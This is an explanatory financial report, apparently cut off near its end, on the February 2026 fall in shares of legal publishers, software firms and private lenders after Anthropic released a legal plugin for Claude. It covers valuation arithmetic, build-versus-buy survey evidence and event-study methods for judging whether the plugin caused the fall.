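LSEG closed on Thursday at £75.86, according to MoneyAM (2026), after recovering almost two fifths of Tuesday's loss. RELX had recovered much less, and was down another 4% during trading on Friday. Thomson Reuters fell again on Thursday even though it raised its dividend and published results close to what analysts expected. American software shares had their worst day of the week on Thursday. ServiceNow fell 7.6% and Salesforce 4.7%, according to Singh and Ahmed. Both are among the largest sellers of enterprise software.

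American software shares rose about 2% on Friday as buyers returned, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. software stocks tumble sparks concerns that AI trade is reshaping markets* (2026), but most of the earlier losses remained. Bloomberg (2026) reported that Thomson Reuters' Toronto shares ended the week down 20%, their steepest weekly fall ever. Morningstar had its worst week since 2009. HubSpot, Atlassian and Zscaler each lost more than 16%, more than RELX lost on the Tuesday, though they sell marketing, project-tracking and security software and have little to do with contracts or case law.

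### Lenders to software companies

Shares in private lenders fell as well. These firms raise money from pension funds, insurers and wealthy individuals and lend it directly to companies. They favoured software companies because subscriptions bring in steady income to pay interest. Investors who expected that income to shrink had reason to doubt that the loans would be repaid, and analysts at the bank Oppenheimer attributed the falls to this worry.

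At their lowest on Tuesday, Blue Owl was down 13% and Ares, KKR and TPG were each down more than 10%, according to Easton, Ren and Reinicke in *Anthropic AI tool sparks US$285 bil rout in software, financial services*. Losses were a little smaller by the close, ranging from 3% to 11% across a group of six that also includes Apollo, Blackstone and Carlyle, according to Oguh, Masoni and Singh in *US software stocks hit by Anthropic wake-up call on AI disruption*. The six regained 0.2% to 5% on Wednesday. In London, ICG, which also manages private loans, lost 8.2% on Tuesday, more than Pearson or Experian.

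The lenders said their exposure was limited. Blue Owl said software made up 8% of the assets it manages, and an Ares executive said "a very small amount of portfolio companies" were at risk. Apollo had cut software's share of its direct lending funds by almost half during 2025, from about 20%.

Ford and Reinicke (2026), in *Trillion-dollar tech wipeout ensnares all stocks in AI’s path*, reported that more than $17.7 billion of loans to American technology companies had dropped to distressed prices over four weeks. At such prices, buyers seriously doubt that the borrower will repay in full. Most of those four weeks came before the legal plugin, so the drop is evidence that investors were already worried about software debt. The plugin added to that worry.

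### The market as a whole

Tuesday was an ordinary bad day for anyone who owned a broad spread of shares. The FTSE 100 reached a record 10,373.28 points during the session and closed at 10,314.59, down 0.3%. Lakshmi reported an 11.8% drop in the British technology index in *FTSE 100 retreats from record high as tech selloff offsets gains*. But gold, silver and copper prices were rebounding from a sharp fall, and the five best performers in the FTSE 100 were all mining companies. Toronto's main index, also helped by mining companies, rose 0.6% on the day Thomson Reuters had its record loss.

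The American indices fell further because technology companies make up more of them. The S&P 500 closed 0.8% down and the Nasdaq Composite 1.4% down, and Nvidia and Microsoft were among the shares that pulled them down most. Most companies in the S&P 500 still rose that day, according to WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Tuesday, 2/3/2026* (2026). Investors were moving money out of software and into makers of physical goods, energy companies and supermarket brands.

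The S&P 500 fell about 2.6% in the three days to Thursday's close, based on the closing level that BNN Bloomberg (2026) reported. On Friday the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, passed 50,000 points for the first time, and by Monday 9 February the S&P 500 had recovered to just short of its record high.

### What the headline totals measure

Reported losses range from $285 billion to $2 trillion. These totals cover different companies over different periods, and they overlap, so adding them together would count some losses twice.

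| Total | Companies covered | Period |
|---|---|---|
| $285 billion | Software, financial services and asset management | 3 February only |
| $611 billion | 164 companies in the same three sectors | The week of 2 to 6 February |
| $830 billion | S&P 500 software and services index | 28 January to 4 February |
| About $1 trillion | S&P 500 software and services index | 28 January to 5 February |
| Almost $1 trillion | Companies in the iShares software fund | Seven days, to 4 February |
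| About $2 trillion | American software companies | From their peak, within the past 12 months |

The $285 billion is Bloomberg's figure for Tuesday alone. Some later accounts give it as the loss for the whole week, but Bloomberg's total for the week is more than twice as large, even after Friday's rebound. Of all the totals, the Tuesday figure comes closest to measuring the market's first reaction to the plugin, but it also includes private lenders and every kind of software company. RELX and Thomson Reuters together lost about $17 billion that day, equal to only 6% of the $285 billion.

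The $830 billion figure comes from Oguh and colleagues, and it is less closely connected with the plugin than most retellings imply. The count starts on 28 January, two days before Anthropic released the plugins. On 29 January Microsoft alone lost $357 billion in market value, equal to more than two fifths of the total, after reporting slower growth in its cloud business. The index lost nearly 13% over the six trading days, and less than 5 percentage points of that came on the Tuesday and Wednesday. The figure also excludes Thomson Reuters, RELX and Wolters Kluwer, the companies at the centre of the story, because they are not members of the S&P 500.

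Two separate calculations produce a loss of $1 trillion. Singh and Ahmed extended the count for the S&P index by one day to include Thursday's 4.6% drop. Ford and Reinicke added up the losses of the companies whose shares the iShares fund holds. The fund manages only about $6 billion, so its investors lost a tiny fraction of the $1 trillion.

The JPMorgan analysts quoted in *Why that $2 trillion software stock wipeout didn't derail the AI bull* (Edwards, 2026) were measuring software companies' losses over a 34% fall from the peak within a 12-month period. Most of that $2 trillion loss occurred outside the first week of February, but Edwards misread the figure and wrote that the companies had lost that much "last week".

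## How could a free plugin make profitable companies worth so much less?

Share prices depend mostly on distant profits, so if investors believed that AI would make companies such as Thomson Reuters and RELX grow a little more slowly for many years, that alone could justify a large fall. They could believe this without expecting the legal plugin to take customers from those companies in 2026.

### How AI could cut a vendor's sales

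The simplest risk is that customers will use a general assistant they already have instead of buying specialist software. If Claude sorts NDAs well enough, a legal department may never buy a separate tool for the job. Morningstar's *Thomson Reuters, RELX, and Wolters Stocks Crushed After Anthropic Debuts Claude Legal* described the risk that in-house teams would do more themselves and buy less from legal technology companies, whose growth would slow. Before the plugin's release, investors had worried mainly about start-ups such as Harvey. Morningstar called the plugin the first direct push into legal technology by a major maker of language models.

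Customers could also build their own tools. Coding agents such as Claude Code can write and test a program from a description, which used to require a team of programmers. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) points out that a customer need not copy a whole product. A department that pays for a professional image editor may use it only to crop pictures, remove backgrounds and export files, which a much simpler program could do.

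A third risk is that many office software companies charge per seat, meaning a fee for each employee who uses the program. Gupta (2026), in *From Tokens to Credits to Outcomes*, explains that serving one more user cost the seller almost nothing, and that the number of users was a fair guide to the program's value to the customer. But per-seat pricing ties the seller's income to the customer's headcount. If 100 contract managers each need a $1,000 licence, the seller receives $100,000 a year. If AI allows 70 people to do the same work, the seller receives $70,000, even though the customer is as satisfied as before and has not switched to a rival. Marchese reported that Adam Shine, an analyst at National Bank of Canada, thought markets were growing more worried that AI would reduce the need for software licences.

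Finally, cheap alternatives could force prices down. *Software rethought*, by the asset manager Robeco (2026), listed the fear that newcomers could use AI to build competing products. A customer can benefit from these products without switching, by mentioning a cheaper offer or showing the seller a working prototype when the contract comes up for renewal. Malo and colleagues think prices may come under pressure before sellers lose any customers.

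### Are customers building instead of buying?

Some companies are replacing paid software vendors with software they build in-house, though it is hard to tell from the surveys how much money is involved. In the 2026 survey of programmers by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site, 18.6% of the 13,338 respondents who build software in-house said they were replacing paid vendors. Malo and colleagues use this figure as their baseline. Many more respondents were building small scripts (77.3%) or internal tools for their own team (63.0%).

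The 18.6% is therefore a share of programmers who already build software and chose to answer a survey, not a share of companies, cancelled contracts or spending. A programmer who replaced a minor utility counts as much as one who replaced a company-wide system. The figure alone cannot show whether replacement is becoming more common. Malo and colleagues propose comparing it with similar surveys by 2028.

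*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), from the consultancy McKinsey, reports that 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against at least one software purchase because its own staff could make the product or feature with coding agents. The figure was 41% in technology companies and 38% in professional services, but only 19% in insurance. McKinsey asked only people whose organisations regularly used AI, and they could answer yes even if their organisation had decided against buying just one feature. Retool, which sells software for building internal tools, found in *Build vs. Buy Shift* (2026) that 35% of teams had replaced at least one subscription product. It surveyed its own customers and other builders, who are more likely than most to have done so.

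National spending figures, however, show a shift toward purchased software. According to Malo and colleagues, purchased packages rose from 46.3% of American firms' software investment in 2022 to 49.6% in 2025, while software that firms built for themselves fell from 14.0% to 13.3%. These figures end before Anthropic launched Cowork. They also measure in-house software by what firms pay their programmers, so they would not include extra software that the same staff produced with AI.

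One reason for the slow shift is that writing a program is only part of its cost. The company must also check it, move its data across, run it, keep it secure and deal with its failures. *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (Klotz, 2026) cites a common estimate that running and maintaining software takes 60% to 80% of its lifetime cost. If writing a program accounts for 30% of the total and AI cuts that part by 80%, the total falls by only 24%, unless AI makes upkeep cheaper too. A software company can also spread its upkeep over thousands of customers and use the same coding agents to improve its product. Klotz concludes that building makes most sense for simple utilities and for custom programs that give a firm an advantage over competitors. Klotz expects companies to keep buying regulated and critical systems, and considers the "SaaSpocalypse" argument overstated for most kinds of business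 software.

The evidence on seats is also mixed. In McKinsey's survey, 39% of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce over the next year. The year before, 32% had expected this, but only about half that share later reported that it had happened. Sellers have also started to charge in other ways. Gupta examined public price lists in September 2026 and found that established companies were adding charges for AI use on top of the seat price, as GitHub did with its coding assistant and Notion with its note-taking software. These charges let sellers earn money from work an agent does, which may make up for some lost seats. Charging by result, such as Intercom's $0.99 for each customer query its AI resolves, was still rare outside customer service.

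A free alternative can grow quickly without shrinking the paid product. Malo and colleagues compared installations of Postman, a paid tool for programmers, with those of Bruno, a free alternative, among Mac users of one installation service. By 2026, Bruno had 54% as many yearly installations as Postman, but Postman's installations had more than doubled since 2019.

Investors had almost none of this evidence on 3 February, so those who sold were acting on a forecast. Robeco noted that month that most software companies were still reporting profits above analysts' estimates.

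### How a small change in growth moves a share price

A simple formula gives the value of a business whose cash flow grows at a steady rate for ever:

**Value = next year's cash flow ÷ (discount rate − growth rate)**

Cash flow here is the money left for the owners after the company has paid its costs and invested in the business. The discount rate is the yearly return investors demand for waiting and for the risk that the money never arrives.

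Suppose a company will produce $100 million next year. If the discount rate is 8% and expected growth is 4%, the difference is 4%, and the company is worth $100 million ÷ 0.04, or $2.5 billion. If its value falls by 14%, to $2.15 billion, the difference must have risen to about 4.65%. If the discount rate is still 8%, expected growth has dropped from 4% to about 3.35%.

That would be hard to notice in the accounts for years. Even after a decade, the company's cash flow would be only about 6% lower than on the old path. The company's value falls by more because, in this example, 69% of it comes from cash that arrives after the first ten years. For the large American companies in the S&P 500, Goldman Sachs put the equivalent share at about 75% in April 2026, according to Siddarth S in *AI disruption puts focus on long-term value of US equities*.

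The required drop depends on how much growth investors expected to begin with.

| Growth expected before the fall | Value as a multiple of next year's cash flow | Growth expected after a 14% fall |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 25 | 3.35% |
| 3% | 20 | 2.19% |
| 2% | 16.7 | 1.02% |

*All three rows assume a discount rate of 8%.*

RELX was closest to the middle row. Before the fall, its shares were worth about 20 times its adjusted net profit for 2025. If we use that profit as next year's cash flow, the 14.4% fall implies that expected growth dropped from about 3% to 2.1%. Goldman Sachs reached similar results with a fuller model. It estimated that lowering long-run growth by one percentage point would reduce the combined value of S&P 500 companies by about 15%, the value of fast-growing companies by 29% and that of slow-growing ones by 10%.

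Companies do not grow at one rate for ever, so analysts usually forecast the first few years separately and apply the formula only to the years after that. Breakingviews, Reuters' financial commentary service, used this method to calculate the growth implied by ServiceNow's price, in an analysis that appears in GMT8 Press' *Under the impact of AI, is the software industry moving towards "zombification"?*. ServiceNow was worth $105 billion including its debt. Analysts expected its yearly cash flow to rise from $5.8 billion in 2026 to $10.3 billion in 2029, and at a discount rate of 10% the cash flow from those four years was worth $27 billion. The remaining $78 billion had to come from cash flow from 2030 onwards, which implied growth of only 0.9% a year. A year earlier, when ServiceNow was worth about $200 billion, the same method gave 5.7%.

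Breakingviews found that share prices implied a median growth rate of 0.9% across 76 software, data and professional services companies. That is below normal inflation, so investors seemed to expect many of these businesses to stagnate but not disappear. But the result depends on analysts' forecasts to 2029, which investors may have stopped believing, and applies one discount rate to very different companies.

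A higher discount rate can also produce the whole fall. In the first example, raising the rate from 8% to 8.65% cuts the value by 14% with no change in expected growth. Matthew Martino, an analyst quoted in Goldman Sachs' *Which Software Companies Will Benefit from AI?* (2026), thought the uncertainty about AI justified a higher return for risk.

The formula also uses a single growth rate, but investors may have had several possible futures in mind. The shares would fall by about 14% if investors came to see a one-in-seven chance that the business would become worthless and otherwise expected no change. An investor could therefore think Thomson Reuters would probably be fine and still have good reason to pay less for it. The share price alone cannot show whether investors expected slower growth, demanded a higher return for the risk or feared a small chance of ruin.

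### Were investors marking down only the legal business?

The table compares the falls with the profits that the plugin could threaten, using the 2025 results of Thomson Reuters (2026), RELX and Wolters Kluwer (2026).

| Company | Profit from legal division | Total profit | Legal share of profit | Share price fall, 3 February |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomson Reuters | $1,356 million | $2,936 million | 46% | 15.8% |
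| RELX | £415 million | £3,342 million | 12% | 14.4% |
| Wolters Kluwer | €183 million | €1,687 million | 11% | 13% |

The Thomson Reuters figures are before depreciation and amortisation, while the other two companies' figures are after. Morningstar's estimates are almost the same, at 45% of operating profit for Thomson Reuters and 10% to 13% for the other two.

Worries about legal work could explain the whole fall in Thomson Reuters shares. If a dollar of profit is worth the same in every division, the legal division made up about 46% of the company's value, and losing about 34% of that division's value would account for the 15.8% fall. The table understates the company's exposure, because its Corporates division also sells Westlaw and Practical Law to companies' legal departments.

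The same reasoning does not work for RELX. Its legal division, LexisNexis, made up about 12% of the company's value if valued on the same terms as the other divisions, but the shares fell by 14.4%. Even if investors had decided that LexisNexis was worth nothing, that would not have explained the whole fall.

That comparison is slightly unfair because RELX has debt. A division's profits support the value of the whole business, which belongs partly to lenders, while the share price reflects only the shareholders' part. RELX's shares were worth about £46.9 billion on 2 February and its net debt was £7.2 billion, so the whole business was worth about £54.1 billion. The legal division's share of that is about £6.7 billion, almost exactly what shareholders lost the next day. For Wolters Kluwer, the legal division's share and the shareholders' loss were both roughly €2.4 billion.

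If the fall reflected only legal work, investors would have valued both companies' legal divisions at nothing, even after allowing for debt. That is very hard to believe of businesses whose profits were growing, especially since the plugin does no legal research. Even if each pound of profit at LexisNexis was worth 50% more than RELX's average, investors would still have cut the division's value by two thirds in a day.

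Investors more likely lowered their growth expectations slightly for every division. RELX earns 39% of its profit from its risk division and 31% from scientific and medical publishing, and Wolters Kluwer earns most of its profit from tax, health and compliance. Anthropic released plugins for finance and biology research on the same day as the legal one, and investors could easily imagine others. By the earlier arithmetic, cutting the whole group's expected growth by less than one percentage point would be enough to explain the fall.

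Morningstar considered another explanation. The old share prices may still have included gains that investors expected AI to bring to legal publishing, and the plugin put those gains in doubt. But Morningstar found this hard to accept, because the shares had been falling over AI since the summer of 2025. It left its estimates of the companies' value unchanged and judged all three undervalued.

### Would agents replace software or use it?

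Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, rejected the idea that AI would make software companies less relevant. Daily Sabah's *Nvidia's Huang shrugs off fears AI could replace software tools* (2026) quotes him calling it "the most illogical thing in the world" at a conference in San Francisco that week. He asked whether a person or a robot would "use tools or reinvent tools". He argued that recent progress in AI had come from teaching models to use tools, which suit them because people designed the tools to work in explicit ways.

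This is a serious objection. An agent that prepares a company's accounts can use the company's existing accounting software, which applies the same rules every time and keeps a record. Building new software would cost more and introduce new errors. Anthropic's plugin also fits Huang's description, since it connects Claude to Slack, Box and Microsoft 365 rather than replacing them. If agents do much more work than people did, they may use such programs more often.

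But software can stay in use and still earn less. The fund manager Baillie Gifford, in *AI and software* (2026), treated agents that coordinate work across existing systems as a separate threat from customers building their own tools. Martino described a similar concern, that if people give their instructions to an agent, the older programs could become "passive data stores" and their owners could lose the power to set prices. Suppose 50 employees each have a seat to search and update a contract database. If an agent does this for them and they read the answers in Claude, the company may need only five seats. The database would be used as much as before, but its owner would lose 90% of the revenue from that customer unless it found another way to charge. The customer may also find it easier to change databases, because its staff no longer have to learn a new program.

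Huang's argument about whether agents will need existing software doesn't settle who gets paid when they use it, which is the subject of the reply. If agents have to go through a seller's product to reach data or get an approval, the seller can charge for their access and so keep its bargaining power. Martino thought simple programs sold per user were the most exposed, while systems for managing and securing data might even gain from agents, so investors had marked down software companies too broadly.

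Huang's objection applies more strongly to Thomson Reuters' Westlaw than to CoCounsel, its AI assistant, as long as Westlaw's content is hard to copy. Claude can review a contract without another company's assistant.

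## Was the plugin really the cause?

The plugin very probably set off the fall in legal publishers' shares on 3 February. It explains much less of the fall in software shares, which had begun earlier, and none of the value the publishers had lost over the previous year. No published study appears to isolate the plugin's effect on that day, so this judgement rests on the order in which shares fell, investors' explanations at the time, and comparisons with other AI announcements.

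### The evidence for the plugin

The selling started in London, hours before American markets opened. Easton and colleagues reported that traders were already blaming a release on Anthropic's website for the falls in RELX, Experian and LSEG. RELX was down 11% and Wolters Kluwer 8.8% by 12:30, according to Sharecast News (2026). Reinicke, Easton and Ren described in *Anthropic AI tool sparks selloff from software to broader market* how the selling spread from legal and data companies to most of the software industry and much of financial technology.

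The legal publishers fell first, and they lost more than three times as much as the S&P 500 software and services index. If investors had become more nervous about software in general, the big American software companies would probably have fallen first and furthest. Poor results cannot explain the publishers' losses either, because neither Thomson Reuters nor RELX had yet published its figures for 2025.

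Thomson Reuters had other bad news. Marchese reported that National Bank of Canada had cut its target for the company's share price from 300 to 190 Canadian dollars earlier that week. But the new target was still well above the market price, and the cut would not explain why RELX and Wolters Kluwer fell before Thomson Reuters did.

The explanation fits Experian and LSEG less well, since neither sells legal research. Investors may have been reacting to Anthropic's finance and data plugins, or to what the legal plugin suggested about the company's plans. Jackson Ader, an analyst at KeyBanc, took the second view, writing in a note that Ford and Reinicke quoted that "tomorrow it might be sales or marketing or finance".

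Traders' explanations call for some caution, because reporters look for a reason whenever prices fall sharply, and traders may repeat what they have just read. But this explanation was circulating while RELX shares were still falling, so it was not invented after the close. Morgan Stanley analysts also named the plugin in a note on Thomson Reuters, though they called it only "a potential negative", a mild phrase for a record fall.

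An explanation that many investors share can also move prices, even if it is wrong. A fund manager who thinks the plugin is harmless may still sell when others are selling because of it. Gil Luria of the investment firm D.A. Davidson told Ford and Reinicke that such selling "self-perpetuates", because falling prices lead other people to sell. If so, the plugin could have started the fall without justifying the size of the drop.

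### Why did the fall wait until Tuesday?

Anthropic released the plugin on a Friday, and its files were public all weekend and throughout Monday's trading. Investors who read and understood everything immediately would have sold on Monday, but the fall came later. The delay leaves room for another cause, though it is weak evidence against the plugin, because the announcement was four paragraphs long, the files were on a site for programmers, and the legal trade press did not cover them until Monday.

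Investors took longer to react to R1, a much better-known release by the Chinese AI company DeepSeek on 20 January 2025. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, found that prices moved mainly between 24 and 27 January, after usage figures and outside analyses of the model had spread. Nvidia then lost 17%. When another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K3 in July 2026, markets reacted almost immediately. The two trading days between the plugin's release and the fall in shares are well within that range.

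### Shares were already falling

By February the legal publishers had been losing value for more than six months. Raymond Blyd, an analyst at the research firm Legalcomplex, told Goodman that shares in Thomson Reuters, RELX and Wolters Kluwer had all peaked before July 2025. After the fall, RELX traded at half its price of a year earlier, according to eWeek's *Anthropic’s Legal AI Tool Debut Hits European Data Company Shares* (2026). That means its shares were already down about 42% before Tuesday's 14.4% loss, so the plugin could account for at most about 8 of the 50 percentage points that RELX lost over the year.

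Thomson Reuters shares had also fallen sharply before Tuesday. Marchese reported during that day's trading that they had lost nearly 50% over the previous 52 weeks. Even if that figure included the morning's fall, the shares had lost about 40% by Monday night.

American software shares were falling faster. The iShares fund of software shares lost 15% in January, its worst month since 2008. By Tuesday it had fallen six days in a row, starting on 27 January, three days before Anthropic released the plugins. The industry's worst day was 29 January, when investors reacted to results from several large companies. AIScroll's *Is This the End of Office Jobs?* reported that the S&P software index fell 8.7% that day, more than twice its loss on 3 February. AIScroll is a minor site, but its figure is consistent with the index's total loss over those six days.

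Weak results were part of the reason. Reinicke and colleagues reported that 71% of the software companies in the S&P 500 had beaten revenue forecasts so far that earnings season, compared with 85% for technology companies as a whole. But ServiceNow fell 11% on 29 January despite strong results, according to AIScroll. Ford and Reinicke noted that neither ServiceNow nor Salesforce had missed its profit forecasts or reported losing customers to AI. Investors seem to have been worried about later years, as they were with the publishers.

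Claude Cowork had already fed that worry. Software shares fell after its launch on 12 January, contrary to Goodman's claim that the launch did not rattle the markets. The Decoder's *Software stocks see worst start to year since 2022* reports that Intuit, which makes tax and accounting software, lost 16% in a week, and Adobe and Salesforce each lost more than 11%. A group of software shares that Morgan Stanley tracks was by then down 15% for the year, after losing 11% in 2025. It was trading at 18 times the next year's expected profits, its lowest ever, compared with an average of more than 55 over the previous decade.

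Investors had already been selling shares in companies that a new AI product seemed to threaten before they sold shares in legal publishers on 3 February. In the last week of January, shares in video-game companies fell after Google began to release Project Genie, which creates virtual worlds from a written description or an image.

Given this history, the plugin was more a trigger than a full explanation. Ford and Reinicke wrote that investors did not see it as a game-changer by itself, but took it seriously because Anthropic's coding tools had already changed how programmers work. A year earlier, the same plugin might have gone almost unnoticed. Its immediate effect on software shares was also small compared with their total loss. *Investors Panic Over Agentic AI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, puts the S&P software index's loss between 12 January and 23 February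 at 25%. The fall of nearly 4% on 3 February was about a sixth of that.

### How an event study works

Economists use event studies to measure how a piece of news affects share prices. They compare a share's actual return, meaning its percentage rise or fall, with the return they would have expected without the news:

**Abnormal return = actual return − expected return**

Researchers usually estimate the expected return from how the share moved with the market over an earlier period, often a few months. If a share normally falls by 1.2% when the market falls by 1%, and the market falls by 0.5% on the day of the news, the share's expected return is −0.6%. If the share actually falls by 5%, its abnormal return is −4.4%.

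The economist then adds up the abnormal returns over an event window, such as the day of the news and the days on either side of it. A wider window includes trading by investors who heard early or reacted late, but it also includes the effects of more unrelated news. Finally, the economist checks whether the total is larger than the share's ordinary ups and downs would produce.

RELX would pass this check easily. The FTSE 100 fell only 0.3% on 3 February, so RELX's abnormal return was about −14% whether it normally moves half as much as the market or one and a half times as much. That is clearly unusual, but the calculation removes only the market's movement, so it cannot show which news caused the rest.

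The choice of benchmark matters more for Thomson Reuters, whose shares fell 15.8%.

| Benchmark | Benchmark's return, 3 February | Thomson Reuters' abnormal return |
|---|---|---|
| Toronto's main index | +0.6% | −16.4% |
| S&P 500 | −0.8% | −15.0% |
| S&P 500 software and services index | nearly −4% | about −12% |

*The table assumes that Thomson Reuters normally moves by the same percentage as each benchmark.*

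The last row assumes that software shares would have fallen anyway. If the plugin caused part of that fall, the −12% understates its effect, but if software shares were falling for other reasons, the first two rows overstate it. An economist therefore has to decide whether the plugin contributed to the fall in software shares before calculating its effect.

It is also hard to date the event, because investors could have learned of the plugin on 30 January, 2 February or 3 February. Choosing 3 February because prices fell that day would make a large estimated effect almost certain. Other news could also have moved prices. Software companies were publishing results throughout the period, and InvestmentNews' *AI fears slam software stocks as Anthropic, Apple sharpen competition* (2026) named Apple in its headline as another source of pressure on 3 February.

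A hundred shares that fall together on one day provide far less evidence than a hundred independent cases, because much the same news moves them all and they affect each other. Adding more companies to the study would therefore help less than studying many announcements, where the effects of unrelated news should partly cancel out.

### What the nearest studies found

The broadest study, *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026), uses 29 model releases by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI between April 2024 and March 2026. It measures AI use through OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to more than 400 models, and calculates how closely each American company's shares had moved with the growth of that use over the previous 13 weeks. Companies whose shares tended to rise when AI use grew quickly had high exposure.

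From the day of a release to five trading days later, the most exposed companies did better than the least exposed by an average of 1.7 percentage points. After the economists allowed for other common influences on share prices, the gap shrank to 0.9 points and the evidence for it weakened. AI releases seem to change investors' views of which companies will gain and lose, but the average effect is far smaller than the publishers' losses on 3 February.

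Borri and colleagues also examined about 140 companies that sell software by subscription. Surprisingly, these companies' shares had no clear link with the growth of AI use over the whole period, and a positive link in the last calendar quarter of the data, apparently January to March 2026. In weeks of that quarter when AI use grew one standard deviation faster than normal, the shares' returns were almost one percentage point higher.

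AI could still have been hurting software companies despite this result, because software shares could fall over the quarter as a whole and still do less badly in the weeks when AI use grew fastest. The result rests on only about 13 weeks, and use of existing models is different from news about a new product. It does show that investors were not selling software shares whenever people used more AI.

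The study does not test whether the plugin caused the fall. Its list of releases includes Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February, but not the plugins released on 30 January, which were not a new model. The main measurement for Opus 4.6 starts two days after the publishers' shares fell on 3 February. A chart of the days before each release includes that date, but it shows only the average over all 29 releases.

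*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) looks more closely at Anthropic. It covers eight technology vendors, such as IBM and Accenture, that earn money from maintaining or replacing old computer systems, and 16 banks, insurers and payment companies that depend on such systems. It compares both groups with seven large software and cloud companies, including Microsoft and Salesforce, over three-day windows.

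| Middle of the window | Anthropic news | Technology vendors | Financial companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 January | An online seminar about using Claude Code in service companies | −2.2% | −1.0% |
| 24 February | Reaction to its promotion of Claude for updating old bank software | −6.4% | −2.6% |
| 5 March | A research report on AI and jobs | 0.0% | −3.1% |

*The figures are average abnormal returns, measured against the seven software and cloud companies.*

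The February result suggests investors distinguished between companies that sell this work and those that buy it. Banks might even benefit from cheaper updates. But how often a company mentioned old systems in its official filings did not clearly predict how far its shares fell. Gong describes the study as exploratory.

Gong's result depends heavily on the choice of window. Starting the February window on the 24th instead of the 23rd shrank the vendors' loss from 6.4% to 0.9%. Most of the fall therefore happened on the 23rd, the day before the supposed event, when the television channel CNBC covered Anthropic's announcement. On the 24th Anthropic also announced links with Salesforce and Intuit, two of the seven companies in the benchmark. If that news raised their shares, it made the vendors look worse by comparison.

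Gong's sample contains no legal publisher, and the January window ended two days before Anthropic released the plugins. The benchmark would also be poor for 3 February, because investors were selling some of the same software companies over AI that day.

Taboga compares the market reactions to DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3 without calculating abnormal returns, because there was too much other news. Both releases came while companies were reporting results, and Kimi K3's also coincided with a wider fall in chip shares and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. Other news could have made the reaction look larger or smaller, so Taboga warns that the effect of a release could have been even larger than the full fall.

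Which companies fell was more informative than how far the market fell. The S&P 500 lost 1.5% after both the DeepSeek and Kimi K3 news, but different companies had the largest losses. DeepSeek's very low reported costs made investors doubt future demand for chips, and Nvidia lost the most. Kimi K3 was not especially cheap, and the heaviest losses were at rival Chinese AI companies, including a 35.1% fall at Zhipu AI. In both cases, the companies that fell most were those for which the news was worst. The same reasoning supports the plugin as the trigger on 3 February, when LegalZoom and the legal publishers were among the biggest losers.

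### Later AI scares

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on Thursday 5 February, two days after the publishers' shares fell. Goodman gives the date as 6 February, but Semafor's *Software stock rout deepens as new Claude tool targets financial work* (2026) reported the release on the Thursday evening. Anthropic promoted the model for financial research, and this time shares in financial data companies fell. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude triggered a trillion-dollar selloff*, reported a 10% drop in FactSet and sharp falls in S&P Global and Moody's, but did not make clear which day they fell.

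The losses again matched the product, which makes coincidence a less likely explanation for 3 February. But there was more competing news on the Thursday, so it is harder to say how much of that day's 4.6% fall in the S&P software index was due to Anthropic. OpenAI released a new coding model the same day, and investors were still reacting to Alphabet's plans to spend more on AI and a disappointing forecast from the chip designer Arm.

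On 20 February Anthropic introduced Claude Code Security, which finds and repairs weaknesses in software, and shares in security software companies fell. Repeated falls like this are better evidence than any single one, because other news would have had to hit the right industry each time to explain them all. The evidence still has a weakness, because journalists are less likely to write about an Anthropic release that moved no shares. Borri and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing releases without regard to how the market reacted, except for one DeepSeek R1 date, which they left out of their calculations.

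Citrini Research, an American investment research firm, published a fictional account of a financial crisis in 2028, in which AI had replaced large numbers of office workers. Software and financial shares fell on Monday 23 February, the next trading day. The episode involved no new product, and the report contained no new information about what AI could do, so any selling it caused came from investors' existing fears. This suggests that nervous investors could sell heavily without a new product such as the plugin.

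Even here the cause is uncertain, because Anthropic's announcement about old bank software also came on 23 February. IBM's shares had their steepest one-day fall since 2000, and most of the vendors' losses in Gong's February window came that day. Gong's method cannot separate the effect of the announcement from the effect of Citrini's story.

The clearest sign that investors were following Anthropic was a rise in Thomson Reuters' shares after good news. On 24 February Anthropic presented Thomson Reuters as a customer that had built its legal assistant with Claude's tools, and Goodman reported that the shares gained 11%. They had fallen earlier, when Anthropic looked like a competitor rather than a supplier.

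## Does owning the content protect legal publishers?

Owning the content protects legal publishers well against a rival that copies their editors' work, but much less against one that has an AI model write its own summaries of public judgments. The February plugin did neither, because it contained no law library. But the investors who sold on 3 February were worried about later products, one of which might offer lawyers legal research as well as an assistant.

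The publishers' defenders say that the quality of a legal assistant is limited by the material it searches, and that Westlaw and LexisNexis have the best material. Artificial Lawyer called the fall in their owners' shares irrational. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) quotes a Thomson Reuters spokesperson on "the intellectual property that fuels fiduciary-grade AI solutions". "Fiduciary-grade" here means reliable enough for professionals who owe legal duties to their clients.

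Sceptics reply that much of the raw legal text is free and that models get better at searching and summarising it every year. Customers may then pay for the assistant and treat the library behind it as a cheap, interchangeable input.

Michael Kennedy of Addleshaw Goddard took a position between the two, describing the sell-off as a bet against growth rather than survival. On that view, law firms would keep their subscriptions, but publishers would find it harder to raise prices or sell them new products.

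### What the publishers add to public law

Harvard Law School's library has scanned about 6.7 million American court decisions and, since 2024, has let anyone use them without restriction. The publishers add three main things to these decisions, some of which would be much harder to replace than others.

Headnotes are the most familiar example. On Westlaw they appear above the judgment, and each links to the passage it summarises. Thomson Reuters tells its editors to keep each headnote to 800 characters where possible and to stay close to the court's language, but also to make sure readers can understand it on its own.

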